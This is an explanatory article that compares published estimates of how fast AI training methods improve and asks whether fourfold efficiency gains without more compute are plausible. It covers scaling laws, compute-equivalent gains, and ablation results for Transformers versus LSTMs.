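# Bottlenecks to algorithmic progress in AI research, and whether fourfold gains without more compute are plausible

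## What is algorithmic progress, and what could a "4x gain" mean?

Algorithmic progress in artificial intelligence is improvement in training methods that lets developers reach the same performance with less computing power. It is one of the two main reasons AI models get better, along with companies using more computing power on each model. *AI software progress*, a page by the research organisation Epoch AI, also counts better data as algorithmic progress.

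Forecasters disagree about what would happen if AI systems did most of this research themselves. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) describes two camps. One expects a feedback loop in which AI systems find better methods, the methods produce smarter systems, and several years of progress fit into one. The other expects something to block the loop. New methods may get harder to find, or research may depend on chips, which companies cannot multiply as easily as software. Much of this argument relies on figures like "a 4x gain", a phrase people use for different things.

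### Training compute, loss and scaling laws

Training a language model means feeding it text and adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until it predicts well what comes next. The text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model's training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, such as multiplications, used to train it, and is measured in FLOP. A common rule estimates it as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. By this rule, training a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes 1.2×10^20 FLOP. The largest models of 2025 took roughly 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, based on a comparison in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025).

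Loss measures a language model's error in predicting the next token. For each token in a test text, the penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, and the loss is the average penalty. The penalty is 1.39 for a probability of one in four and 2.08 for one in eight. Even a perfect model would have some loss, because text is not completely predictable.

A scaling law is a formula for how loss falls as models and datasets grow. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give the most widely used form, here with simpler letters:

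L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens, E is the loss that no model can avoid, and the other letters are constants that researchers fit to experiments. If a developer splits the compute C optimally between N and D, the avoidable loss, L − E, falls as a small power of C. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured an exponent of 0.093 in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. With an exponent of 0.1, quadrupling the compute reduces the avoidable loss by about 13%, and halving that loss takes about a thousand times the compute.

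Loss is only a proxy for what people want from a model. Lourie and colleagues rely on an earlier finding that models with equal loss have equal abilities if they were trained on the same data. Comparing loss is unreliable when the data differ, which is a problem because the effect of better data is one of the things researchers want to measure.

### Putting a number on a better method

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, introduced the compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which training compute would have to rise for the old method to match the new one's performance. If the old method needs 10^22 FLOP to reach some loss and the new one needs 5×10^21, the gain is 2x. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, work out a historical case. The best older system for translating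 English into French took 7.7×10^19 FLOP to train, and an early Transformer, the design behind today's language models, did at least as well with 3.3×10^18, a gain of a little over 20x.

The measure leaves out savings in time and money that do not change the number of operations. FlashAttention, which computes a Transformer's attention while moving less data on the chip, has a compute-equivalent gain of about 1x, yet it cut the training time of Sanderson and colleagues' larger test model from 484 to 320 minutes.

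Some people do count such savings. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, calls a method a 2x "compute multiplier" if it achieves for $5 million what used to cost $10 million, and has guessed that progress runs at about 4x a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that this guess may involve double-counting. Suppose a company buys more chips, but goes from using 60% of its chips' capacity to 40% because the larger number is harder to coordinate. If its engineers then get usage back to 60%, this could be counted as a 1.5x gain in methods, but the company will already have counted the extra chips as extra compute.

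Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the accumulated compute-equivalent gains from better methods. In an example from METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, a later model uses twice the compute of an earlier one, and its methods need half as much compute for the same result. The later model has 4x the effective compute, but only 2x of that is algorithmic progress. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), an early use of the idea, estimated that the effective compute of the largest AI experiments grew by a factor of 7.5 million between 2012 and 2018, with 300,000x from raw compute and 25x from better methods.

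An estimate of effective compute also depends on how performance is measured. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give "4× effective compute relative to GPT-4 test loss" as an example of how regulators might state a limit, and note that a different test would give a different number. METR did not use loss because it misses what models learn in later stages of training, such as reasoning at length before they answer. Its definition instead relies on a hypothetical panel of experts who judge how valuable each model's work is.

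### The inputs to research

Developing better methods takes labour, R&D compute and data. Labour is the work of researchers and engineers, and increasingly of AI systems that stand in for them. R&D compute is the computing power a company uses for experiments rather than final training runs. Companies spend far more on it than on final runs. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which about $500 million went to the final runs of released models. The final runs' share was about 23% at the Chinese company MiniMax and 12% at its competitor Z.ai.

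In the scaling law, D is the amount of training text. The quality of that text also affects how much a model learns from each operation. If a company filters out bad text or pays experts to write good examples, the resulting improvement counts as a compute-equivalent gain, even if the training algorithm has not changed.

### Three meanings of "4x"

In the plainest sense, a 4x gain is a fourfold rise in training efficiency, so a model that used to take 4×10^24 FLOP to train now takes 10^24. This definition doesn't specify the source of the gain, which may be more compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains why with a graph of capability against training compute. Some methods shift the whole line to the left, which gives the same saving at every level of compute, while others make the line steeper, so the saving grows as compute increases.

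Suppose that the avoidable loss falls as compute to the power −0.08 under the old method and −0.10 under the new one. Setting the two losses equal shows that the compute-equivalent gain grows as C^(1 − 0.08/0.10), or C^0.2, where C is the compute the old method would need. When C rises a thousandfold, the gain becomes 1,000^0.2 times as large, or almost exactly 4 times, without any further algorithmic improvement.

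For this reason, a stricter meaning of "4x" counts only compute-independent gains, which are about the same size at every scale of training. It excludes compute-dependent gains, which are small or absent in small runs and grow with scale. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) quotes Amodei as saying that AI companies often find methods worth about 1.2x and sometimes one worth 2x. Two 2x methods or eight 1.2x methods would make 4x if their gains multiplied cleanly, but in Gundlach and colleagues' tests the gains fell short of that.

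The boundary is blurry. Sanderson and colleagues describe a continuum, and Josephson counts a method as compute-independent even if its benefit grows with scale, as long as some benefit already appears in small runs. The stricter meaning also excludes some gains that the phrase "without more compute" would cover. A company that already has many chips might discover a method that helps only in very large runs. Its efficiency could rise fourfold with no new chips, while a university laboratory that copied the method would gain nothing.

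People also use "4x" to mean research that runs four times as fast. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) defines this speed-up as how many weeks of work without AI help would yield the same progress as one week with it, with training compute held roughly fixed. METR's survey question about "3X" faster progress, however, was about effective compute, so faster growth in hardware would count towards it.

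Making researchers faster also doesn't speed up research by the same factor. Kokotajlo and Lifland imagine an AI system that makes writing research code about a hundred times faster, but they guess that research as a whole would go only five times as fast, because people would still have to wait for experiments and decide what to try next.

A fourfold gain in efficiency and a fourfold research speed-up are very different in size. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the compute required for a given performance halves about every 8 months. At that rate, efficiency rises about 2.8x (2^1.5) in a year and 4x in 16 months. If research ran four times as fast, efficiency would rise 64x (2^6) in a year.

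| Time passed | Efficiency at the 8-month trend | Efficiency if research runs four times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.4x | 4x |
| 8 months | 2x | 16x |
| 12 months | 2.8x | 64x |
| 16 months | 4x | 256x |

The right-hand column assumes that the whole trend comes from research. If half of it (0.75 halvings a year) came from larger training runs that made existing methods more effective, faster research would speed up only the other half. There would then be 3.75 halvings in the year, for a rise of about 13x. If training runs also stopped growing, the rise would be 8x. The one-half is only an illustration, but it shows how much the effect of faster research depends on where past gains came from.

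### Where a method works and what it costs to find

People debating algorithmic progress often conflate whether a method works at any training scale with whether anyone can discover it without large experiments.

Finding the Transformer took little compute, although its advantage grows with scale. Gundlach and colleagues compared it with the LSTM, the older design it replaced, and found a gain of about 8x at an easy loss target and 29x at a harder one. Barnett estimates that all the models in the original Transformer paper took 4×10^19 FLOP to train, on a single machine with eight chips. That is less than a hundred-thousandth of the compute used in one large training run in 2025. Barnett counts only published experiments, so the total including failed ones was higher.

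Filtered training text is nearly the reverse case. Barnett puts the compute for the experiments in one 2024 study of filtering at 1.25×10^23 FLOP, about 3,000 times the figure for the Transformer. But Gundlach and colleagues report that datasets in the same study already differed in efficiency in runs of 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP, so the benefit did not require a single run nearly as large as the total. It is less clear whether the benefit stays the same size in the largest runs.

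Proving that a method works can take more resources than discovering it. Even if a method gave the same 1.2x gain at every scale, its inventors wouldn't know this until someone had tried it in a large run. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale."

Lourie and colleagues partly blame careless small experiments. Small models are very sensitive to settings such as the learning rate, which controls how strongly each batch of text changes the parameters. The researchers could not see a scaling law when they tried 4 combinations of settings per model size, but trying 256 gave them an accurate one from models of 4 to 34 million parameters. The smallest of these train in under an hour on one chip. These results make discovery with little compute look more feasible, though the largest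 test model had only 268 million parameters, and the researchers expect research on data to need other techniques.

FLOP counts also don't measure how much hardware researchers need. Nine of the 36 methods in Barnett's catalogue took a negligible number of operations to develop, but many of these spread work over a large number of chips, and their inventors needed the chips to test them. Testing ZeRO, a memory-saving technique, took hardware equivalent to about 50 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

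A takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. If large algorithmic gains require ever larger training runs or experiments, a takeoff would slow down whenever the supply of chips did. If they don't, it could proceed on existing chips. Whether gains require more compute also determines how much export controls and compute caps can achieve, since these hold back a developer's methods only where finding or using those methods takes more chips than the developer can get.

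## How fast have training methods improved?

Almost all published estimates of algorithmic progress come from comparing models from several years and calculating how quickly the training compute needed for a fixed level of performance fell. The estimates range from less than 2x to about 60x a year. Much of the spread comes from differences in how researchers measure performance and which models they compare.

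### Image recognition, 2012 to 2019

Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown made one of the first such measurements at OpenAI, in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. Their baseline was AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that set off the modern wave of interest in neural networks. Their copy of AlexNet had the correct label among its five best guesses 79.1% of the time. They trained newer designs, mostly from public code, and recorded how many operations each one used to match that accuracy. AlexNet needed 4.3 times as many operations as GoogLeNet (2014) and 44 times as many as EfficientNet (2019). The number of operations needed therefore halved about every 16 months, an efficiency gain of 1.68x a year.

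Every number in this method comes from a real training run rather than a formula, but the result is still sensitive to small choices. AlexNet trained for 90 passes over the images, though it had nearly all of its final accuracy after 62. Stopping there would have reduced the measured gain from 44x to 30x. The rate also varies by task. In translation, a Transformer from 2017 matched a system from 2014 with 61 times less compute, so the compute required halved every six months. Hernandez and Brown suspected that 44x was too low even for images, because the measurement starts with AlexNet and ignores how much compute an older method would have needed to match it.

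Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu later fitted a statistical model to published results on the same image task. They estimated a halving time of 9 months, with an interval of 4 to 25 months, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026).

### Language models, 2012 to 2023

The 8-month halving time for language models comes from the same statistical approach. Ho and colleagues gathered results for more than 400 models from about 200 papers, tested 25 models themselves, and ended up with 231 usable models. For each, they knew the publication date, the number of parameters N, the number of training tokens D, and the loss on one of three standard test texts. Two came from Wikipedia, and the third was the older Penn Treebank.

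They then added time to the scaling law L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b. In place of N and D they put an effective model size and an effective amount of data:

N_eff = N · e^(g·(Y − Y0))

D_eff = D · e^(h·(Y − Y0))

Y is the year of publication, Y0 is a fixed starting year, and g and h are yearly growth rates. Written out, the equation becomes

L = E + (A/N^a) · e^(−a·g·(Y − Y0)) + (B/D^b) · e^(−b·h·(Y − Y0))

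The two exponential factors shrink every year, so the equation predicts a lower loss for a 2023 model than for a 2013 model with the same N and D. Training compute is about 6ND, so the two growth rates add, and the compute needed for a given loss halves every ln 2/(g + h) years. If g and h were both 0.5, for example, effective size and effective data would each grow by 65% a year, and the compute needed would halve every 8.3 months.

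Fitting the equation means finding the constants that best reproduce the 231 losses. Comparing large and small models from about the same year helps determine a and b, and comparing old and new models of similar size helps determine g and h. But the newer models were usually bigger, which makes the two effects hard to separate. The data also couldn't determine E, so the team generally set it to zero, after checking that this hardly changed the halving time.

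The first version of the paper gives an error range of about 5 to 14 months, one of two in circulation for this estimate. The range comes from the team's preferred variant of the equation, out of around 90 compared, which uses a single rate of progress for all three test texts. That variant gave a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The interval reflects noise in the data but not uncertainty about the choice of equation.

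The version published at NeurIPS later in 2024 gives about 2 to 22 months. This matches what Ho and colleagues got when they pooled all the forms of the equation they had compared, which was a median of 7.5 months with an interval of 1.7 to 22.5. (The abstract calls this a 90% interval, and the body of the paper calls it 95%.) Their preferred form alone now gave 6.1 months, with an interval of 3.3 to 11.3. The wider range therefore seems to come mainly from uncertainty about which equation is right, although Epoch AI notes that the team had also updated its data.

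A doubling time of 5 to 14 months means a yearly gain of 1.8x to 5.3x, and one of 2 to 22 months means 1.5x to 64x. Ho and colleagues were sceptical of the fast end.

If the central rate held from 2014 to 2023, better methods were worth as much by 2023 as a roughly 22,000-fold increase in compute. Nobody has observed a gain that large, and no comparison within the dataset shows even 10,000x. Physical training compute grew about a million-fold over the same years, so it probably contributed more than methods did. The team attributed 60–95% of the fall in predicted error to larger models and datasets, and 5–40% to better methods. The Transformer alone was equivalent to about 7.2x more compute (interval 3.3x to 45.7x), or nearly two years of progress at the central rate.

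The equation represents methods only by the date, so it wrongly treats all developers in a given year as having equally good methods. If the developers with the best methods also train the largest models, the equation will attribute to size some of what the methods achieved. Anson Ho, the paper's first author, wrote in Epoch AI's review that this objection, from the researcher Parker Whitfill, was "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal." The bias could make the estimate too high or too low, and true growth might be as much as nine times slower than estimated.

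### Estimates from benchmark scores

Loss on Wikipedia articles is a poor guide to what recent models can do. Benchmarks test more useful skills, but most of them last only a year or two before the best models get nearly everything right. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this by joining many benchmarks into one scale. Their equation for a model's score on a benchmark is

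score = σ(s · (C − H))

C is the model's capability, H is how hard the benchmark is, and s is how sharply scores rise as capability passes that level. The S-shaped function σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 1, and gives 0.5 when C equals H. The team fitted all these values together, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models that never took the same test are still placed on the same scale, as long as other models took both tests. GPT-4's capability came out at 1.60 and GPT-5's at 2.65. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a general score that Epoch AI keeps up to date, uses the same method in different units.

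Capability then goes into a second equation:

C = k · log F + b

F is training compute in FLOP and k is the amount of capability that each proportional increase in compute buys. The last term, b, covers everything else, and the team treats it as algorithmic quality. (It has nothing to do with the exponent b in the scaling law.)

To find k, the researchers looked for families of models that a developer had trained at several sizes with the same data and methods. Only three families had enough data, all of them generations of Meta's LLaMA with four models each. Their average slope gave a k of 0.168. The researchers could then calculate b for any other model by subtracting k · log F from its capability. They left out distilled models, which learn from the output of a stronger model. Among the remaining models at the frontier of capability, b rose by 0.297 a year. That has the same effect as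 adding 0.297/0.168, or 1.77, to log F, which multiplies F by e^1.77, or about 6. Their central estimate is therefore that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about 6 each year.

Because k is part of an exponent, small errors in it change the estimate a lot. The LLaMA 2 family, with a k of 0.20, implies about 4x a year, while LLaMA 3.1, with a k of 0.12, implies about 20x. The researchers were suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but saw no strong reason to exclude it. Across the three families, the plausible range runs from 1x (no progress) to 50x.

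Ho and colleagues also got a higher figure, about 9x a year with a range of 3x to 40x, by following the models with the highest b at each date, which are the ones that did the most with their compute. A model can be among the most capable of its time simply because it is large, so selecting by b instead of capability comes closer to measuring how fast the best available methods improved. But this selection also favours models whose training compute has been underestimated, since that inflates their b.

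On the same scale, the capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year. If b alone adds about 0.3 units a year, more than half of that growth would have happened with no increase in training compute. But this assumes that k stays the same as methods improve, meaning that the gains don't depend on the amount of compute. The researchers didn't have enough data to test this assumption.

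### Average progress and record-low compute

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, dealt with the objection about unequal developers by giving each major developer its own term. They collected training compute and scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of language models, for 809 models from October 2022 to March 2025. Their equation is

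ln(y/(1 − y)) = constant + β · log c + period + developer + remainder

Here y is the model's score and c is its training compute. Ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the left-hand side. At equal compute, models from the last nine months of the data beat models from the first twelve months by the same margin that 7.5x the compute would give. The midpoints of those periods are about 19 months apart, so the rate of improvement is roughly 3.5x a year. On a set of hard mathematics problems, the same method gave 11x instead of 7.5x.

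The differences between models of the same period were much larger than that. One developer's models used compute about 61 times as efficiently as those of small developers. Even among models from the same company, those at the 90th percentile of efficiency were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. Because methods vary so much at any given date, a rate of progress depends heavily on whose methods it tracks.

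The same dataset can give much faster rates. Besides average efficiency, Mertens and colleagues measured the smallest amount of compute with which any model had reached a modest score, 15% after correcting for guesses. This minimum fell 50-fold in roughly two years among major developers, and nearly 8,000-fold when they included small developers. Meanwhile, the compute used for the highest-scoring models rose almost 5,000-fold and explained 80–90% of those models' performance.

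*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), also tracks record-low compute. It fits a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached some capability with less training compute than any model before them, and estimates that the compute needed falls 16x to 60x a year. This is "catch-up" progress because these models mostly reach levels that a bigger model has already reached, and their developers can learn from that model. Lines through a few record-holders can also give absurd results. Epoch AI's review mentions that GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well, and took around a fifth of the compute to train. A fivefold gain every month would compound to more than 200 million-fold in a year.

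Some evidence points towards much slower progress. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the highest score that models typically reach with a given amount of pre-training compute. On four of six benchmarks, the limit estimated from earlier models still described later ones well. In mathematics, the limit rose steadily. This suggests that part of the progress other studies measure is ordinary models catching up with the best ones, and that the limit itself has risen mainly in a few skills.

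The estimate from text loss can be checked against prices. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reports that, after adjusting for cheaper hardware, the price of running open models at a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, fell 3.2x a year (interval 1.5x to 6.8x). That is close to the text-loss estimate, but the two measure slightly different things, because a developer can make a model cheaper to run by using more compute to train a smaller one.

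### Figures from people inside the companies

Outsiders have to guess the training compute of most leading models. The companies know it but have published little about their rate of progress. The best-known figure is from the January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, in which Amodei guessed "maybe ~4x/year". He contrasted this with 1.68x a year from a 2020 paper, a rate that matches the result for image recognition, and said progress had probably sped up a good deal since.

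The essay gives no calculation, but it says that companies usually find methods worth 1.2x or 2x and "every once in a while" find one worth about 10x. At 4x a year, a 10x method equals 20 months of progress, so the rate in any one year could depend on whether a company found one.

Amodei also says that new hardware shifts the cost curve in the same way as better methods, and that the old 1.68x figure left hardware out. The 1.68x and 4x figures therefore may not cover the same things. He wrote the essay to show that a cheap model from the Chinese company DeepSeek was no surprise. At 4x a year, he argued, a model as good as the American ones of a year earlier should cost three or four times less to train, and a somewhat weaker one about eight times less. This works as a rough account of costs, but it doesn't isolate algorithmic progress.

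Anthropic's safety policy includes another estimate from inside an AI company, a gain of 3x a year from post-training, which is everything developers do to a model after it has learned to predict text. Epoch AI points out that Anthropic calls the estimate informal and doesn't explain it. If pre-training methods also improve by about 3x a year, and the two gains multiply, the total gain would be about 9x a year.

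Anson Ho made a similar estimate in Epoch AI's review of February 2026, putting progress at around 10x a year once post-training is included, with an 80% chance that the true rate lies between 2x and 50x. Ho is an outsider who co-wrote two of the main studies, so this is a judgement about the same evidence, not a new measurement. Ho also warned that the number "might change depending on the day." A simple comparison of models in the review gives a lower rate, 2x to 5x a year. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but does far better on a test of general knowledge.

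### What the estimates mix together

These studies estimate algorithmic progress indirectly, by measuring how much models improved and subtracting the part that more training compute would explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the remainder to the Solow residual, the part of economic growth left after economists account for labour and capital. Anything that improves a model without appearing in the compute figure is therefore counted as algorithmic progress.

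Better data is probably the largest such item. If efficiency improved 10x a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Yet Ho points out that the two models have fairly similar designs. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that much of the improvement comes from the training data. Between those two models, developers moved from largely unfiltered web pages to carefully processed text, much of it written by other models. Millidge argues from experience and presents little evidence, but spending on data supports the claim. Surge AI, which sells training data, has passed $1 billion in revenue. Ho and colleagues' study of text loss can't settle the matter, because its equation can't separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better text.

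Better data and better algorithms can both reduce the compute needed to reach a given performance, and for that measure it doesn't matter which one produced the gain. The distinction matters a great deal for forecasts, though, because improvements to data may run into different limits from improvements to algorithms.

Distillation causes a more serious error because it hides compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the abilities of the BERT model and took only 3% as much compute to train. On paper that is a gain of more than 30x, but DistilBERT could not have existed without BERT, and the usual figures leave out the compute used to train BERT. A company can use distillation to reach any level that some model has already reached, but not to get past the best existing model. The benchmark study by Ho and colleagues excluded known distilled models for this reason. Trends in record-low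 compute are more exposed to the problem because they track low-compute models that catch up with high-compute ones.

Post-training biases the estimates in both directions. The study of text loss ignores it, so it misses one of the main recent sources of improvement. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concludes that gains increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after initial training. One of these is reinforcement learning, which teaches a model to write code or solve scientific problems but doesn't affect pre-training loss (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*).

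Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives an idea of how much this leaves out. Perplexity is another way of expressing loss, and open-weight models are ones anybody can download. Ivanov found that when the loss of the underlying model stays the same, the ECI scores of open-weight reasoning models rise 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall, with an interval of 35% to 75%. Measuring only loss would therefore miss roughly half of the recent improvement among these models. It isn't clear that the same is true of the leading companies' closed models.

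Benchmark studies capture the effects of post-training, but they seldom have data on how much compute it took. Some developers now use a lot of compute at this stage, and if a study counts only pre-training compute, part of the gain from that extra compute looks like the result of better methods. Epoch AI's review estimates the gain from the first reasoning models at roughly 10x on some science and mathematics tests, but there is too little public data on post-training compute to turn such cases into a yearly rate.

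Developers also tune models for the benchmarks that outsiders use to compare them. A model may then score better without being much more useful, which makes progress look faster than it is. Ho thinks this calls for only a small correction, because models that improve on benchmarks usually improve elsewhere too, but can't say how small.

### How long a fourfold gain takes

In the plainest sense of "4x", a fourfold rise in training efficiency takes ln 4/ln r years at a yearly rate of r.

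| What the estimate tracks | Source | Gain per year | Time to reach 4x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition, 2012–2019 | *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* | 1.7x | 32 months |
| Loss on text, 2012–2023 | Ho and colleagues | 2.8x | 16 months |
| MMLU-Pro scores, 2022–2025 | Mertens and colleagues | about 3.5x | 13 months |
| An insider's guess, January 2025 | Amodei | 4x | 12 months |
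| Many benchmarks, most capable models | Ho and colleagues | 6x | 9 months |
| Many benchmarks, best algorithmic quality | Ho and colleagues | 9x | 8 months |
| Best guess including post-training, 2026 | Epoch AI | 10x | 7 months |
| Record-low compute, 2023–2025 | MIRI | 16x to 60x | 4 to 6 months |

In this sense fourfold gains are routine. The central estimates for language models imply that one takes between four and sixteen months, and even at 1.5x a year, the slow end of the NeurIPS range, it would take less than four years. The estimates near 3x or 4x a year are the easiest to defend as an average for the whole field, because they come from different kinds of data and don't depend on a handful of record-holders. Including post-training probably raises the rate, but nobody has measured by how much. The trend studies also stop before 2026. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting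 a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's pre-training loss began to fall that year about seven times faster than it had from 2022 through 2025.

These rates don't show that a developer could have gained 4x without more compute. All of them come from years when the largest training runs kept growing. Gundlach and colleagues also trace most of the measured pre-training gain to two innovations that save more compute as runs get larger.

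## Which gains do not depend on the scale of training?

The two innovations are the switch from LSTMs to Transformers and a rule for dividing training compute between model size and the amount of training text. Gundlach and colleagues identified them by training small models with and without various methods and measuring how much compute each method saved. Methods whose benefits do not depend on the scale of training accounted for only a small part of the total gain. Results from a public contest to train a small model as fast as possible suggest that such methods can achieve more.

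### Two curves with different slopes

A long short-term memory network, or LSTM, processes text one token at a time and stores information from earlier tokens in a memory of fixed size, so each step can start only after the previous one finishes. A Transformer keeps all the earlier tokens available and uses a mechanism called attention to weight each one by its relevance to the current token. It can process every token of a text at once during training, but the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length.

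Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters for the Transformers and 20.5 million for the LSTMs. They used the same text for both and tuned the learning rate of each design in the same way. Then they fitted a curve to the best loss each design reached at each level of compute:

LSTM: L = 1.9 + 39.7 · C^(−0.067)

Transformer: L = 1.9 + 86.2 · C^(−0.093)

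C is training compute in FLOP, and 1.9 is the unavoidable loss on this text. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the avoidable part of each model's loss is a straight line whose slope is the exponent. The horizontal distance between the lines shows the compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more compute the LSTM needs to reach the same loss. The Transformer's line is steeper, so this gain increases with compute.

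Repeating the earlier calculation with exponents of 0.067 and 0.093 instead of 0.08 and 0.10 gives a gain that grows as C^(1 − 0.067/0.093), or about C^0.28, where C is the LSTM's compute. A tenfold rise in compute nearly doubles the gain, and a 140-fold rise quadruples it. This fits the gains of about 8x and 29x at the easier and harder loss targets, because the LSTM needs roughly 100 times as much compute to reach the harder target as the easier one.

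According to the same formulas, the two designs would perform equally well at about 10^13 FLOP, and the LSTM would be better below that. This is far below the range of the experiments, but Sanderson and colleagues note that earlier work on speech recognition found LSTMs more efficient than Transformers at small scales.

The reason the slopes differ is less clear. Sanderson and colleagues point to the Transformer's ability to process tokens in parallel, which helps only when a developer has enough hardware. Parallelism explains why Transformers train faster on large clusters, but not why they need fewer operations to reach a given loss.

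### Putting old components back

Gundlach and colleagues ran ablation experiments on a modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters to see what newer methods contribute. They replaced one newer component at a time with its older counterpart and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss.

| Newer method | Older method | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation before each layer | Normalisation after each layer | 1.87x |
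| AdamW optimiser | SGD optimiser | 1.67x |
| Rotary position encoding | Sinusoidal position encoding | 1.44x |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU activation function | 1.17x |
| RMSNorm | Layer normalisation | 1.09x |
| Cosine learning-rate schedule | Earlier schedules | under 1.05x |

Normalisation rescales the numbers that pass between a model's layers. The optimiser is the rule for changing the model's parameters based on its prediction errors. Position encoding provides attention with the order of the tokens. An activation function is a simple curve that a layer passes its numbers through.

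Leaving out the optimiser, these gains multiply to 3.55x. But when the team put all the other old components back at once, approximating the Transformers of 2017, the modern version was only 1.33x as efficient as that older design. They compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it might run worse than in a Model T because nothing around it fits. Testing one component at a time can therefore overstate what each invention added.

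The 1.33x figure is uncertain. It comes from fitted curves, and estimating the gain directly from individual training runs gives 2.7x. Both figures are below 4x, and developers took several years to find the changes that produced these gains.

The modern and older Transformers had nearly the same slopes, 0.093 and 0.089, and Gundlach and colleagues conclude that these methods are compute-independent. They also found little difference in slope between the two optimisers. But even a small difference matters over a large enough range of compute. Taken at face value, the gap between 0.089 and 0.093 would make the gain from the newer components about 1.8 times as large at 10^22 FLOP as at 10^16.

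### What the gains add up to

The second big innovation is a better way to divide compute between model size and training text, and it takes no extra compute to apply. A developer with a fixed amount of compute can train a large model on a little text or a small model on a lot. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended using most of any extra compute to make the model larger. With ten times the compute, their formula gives a model about 5.4 times as large but only 1.9 times as much training text. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that model size and training text should grow at about the same rate, so ten times the compute would roughly triple each. This is known as the Chinchilla rule, after the model they trained to test it. Later researchers attributed the earlier error partly to the small size of the models Kaplan's team used and to leaving some parameters out of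 the count.

The gain from switching away from the wrong rule grows with scale. Gundlach and colleagues derived a formula that puts this gain at only about 1.2x at 10^20 FLOP, but 3.7x at 1.3×10^22 and about 46x at 10^25. This assumes that developers would otherwise have followed the OpenAI formula exactly. For many models, nobody outside the company knows which rule the developer used, so the 3.7x is not an observed saving.

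The team then estimated the total gain since LSTMs for a training run of 1.3×10^22 FLOP, their figure for the compute of notable models in 2023.

| Source of the gain | Factor | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing LSTMs with Transformers | 352x | 72% |
| Rebalancing model size and text | 3.7x | 16% |
| Compute-independent methods | 2.6x | 12% |
| All together | about 3,360x | 100% |

The shares are on a logarithmic scale because the factors multiply. The 2.6x is roughly the measured 1.33x multiplied by an assumed 2x for mixture-of-experts models, which the team didn't test.

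Ho and colleagues' trend implies a 22,000x gain from 2012 to 2023, which is 6.5 times this total. Better data, better tokenization and many small unlisted methods could account for the difference. The older estimate could also be too high.

But the 352x is an extrapolation. The largest Transformer in the scaling experiments took about 2×10^17 FLOP to train, by the usual estimate of six times parameters times tokens, so the team extended its curves to runs tens of thousands of times larger. If the losses measured at 10^16 FLOP are kept fixed, making the difference in slope 25% smaller lowers the total from 3,360x to 485x, and making it 25% larger raises the total to 35,860x. LSTMs might also have scaled better if researchers had spent as many years tuning large ones as they have Transformers. The exact total is therefore weak evidence, but the two scale-dependent changes made up most of the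 gain in every variant the team tried.

For small training runs of 10^16 FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the same methods could yield a gain of only about 20x over the whole period, or 1.3x a year. For comparison, they estimate that Moore's law made hardware 32x more efficient in a decade. Including rough estimates from other studies for better data (up to 3x) and better tokenisation (about 1.7x), the total gain is still under 100x.

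This also undermines the idea of a single rate of progress. Suppose a developer trains the same kind of mixture-of-experts Transformer every year, using more compute each time. Its efficiency gain over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, but its gain over an ordinary Transformer stays at 2x, which implies no progress. If much of the historical trend comes from gains that grow with compute, the trend would slow once compute stopped growing, even if researchers kept finding new methods at the same rate.

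### A gain of 3.5x that shrank in a larger model

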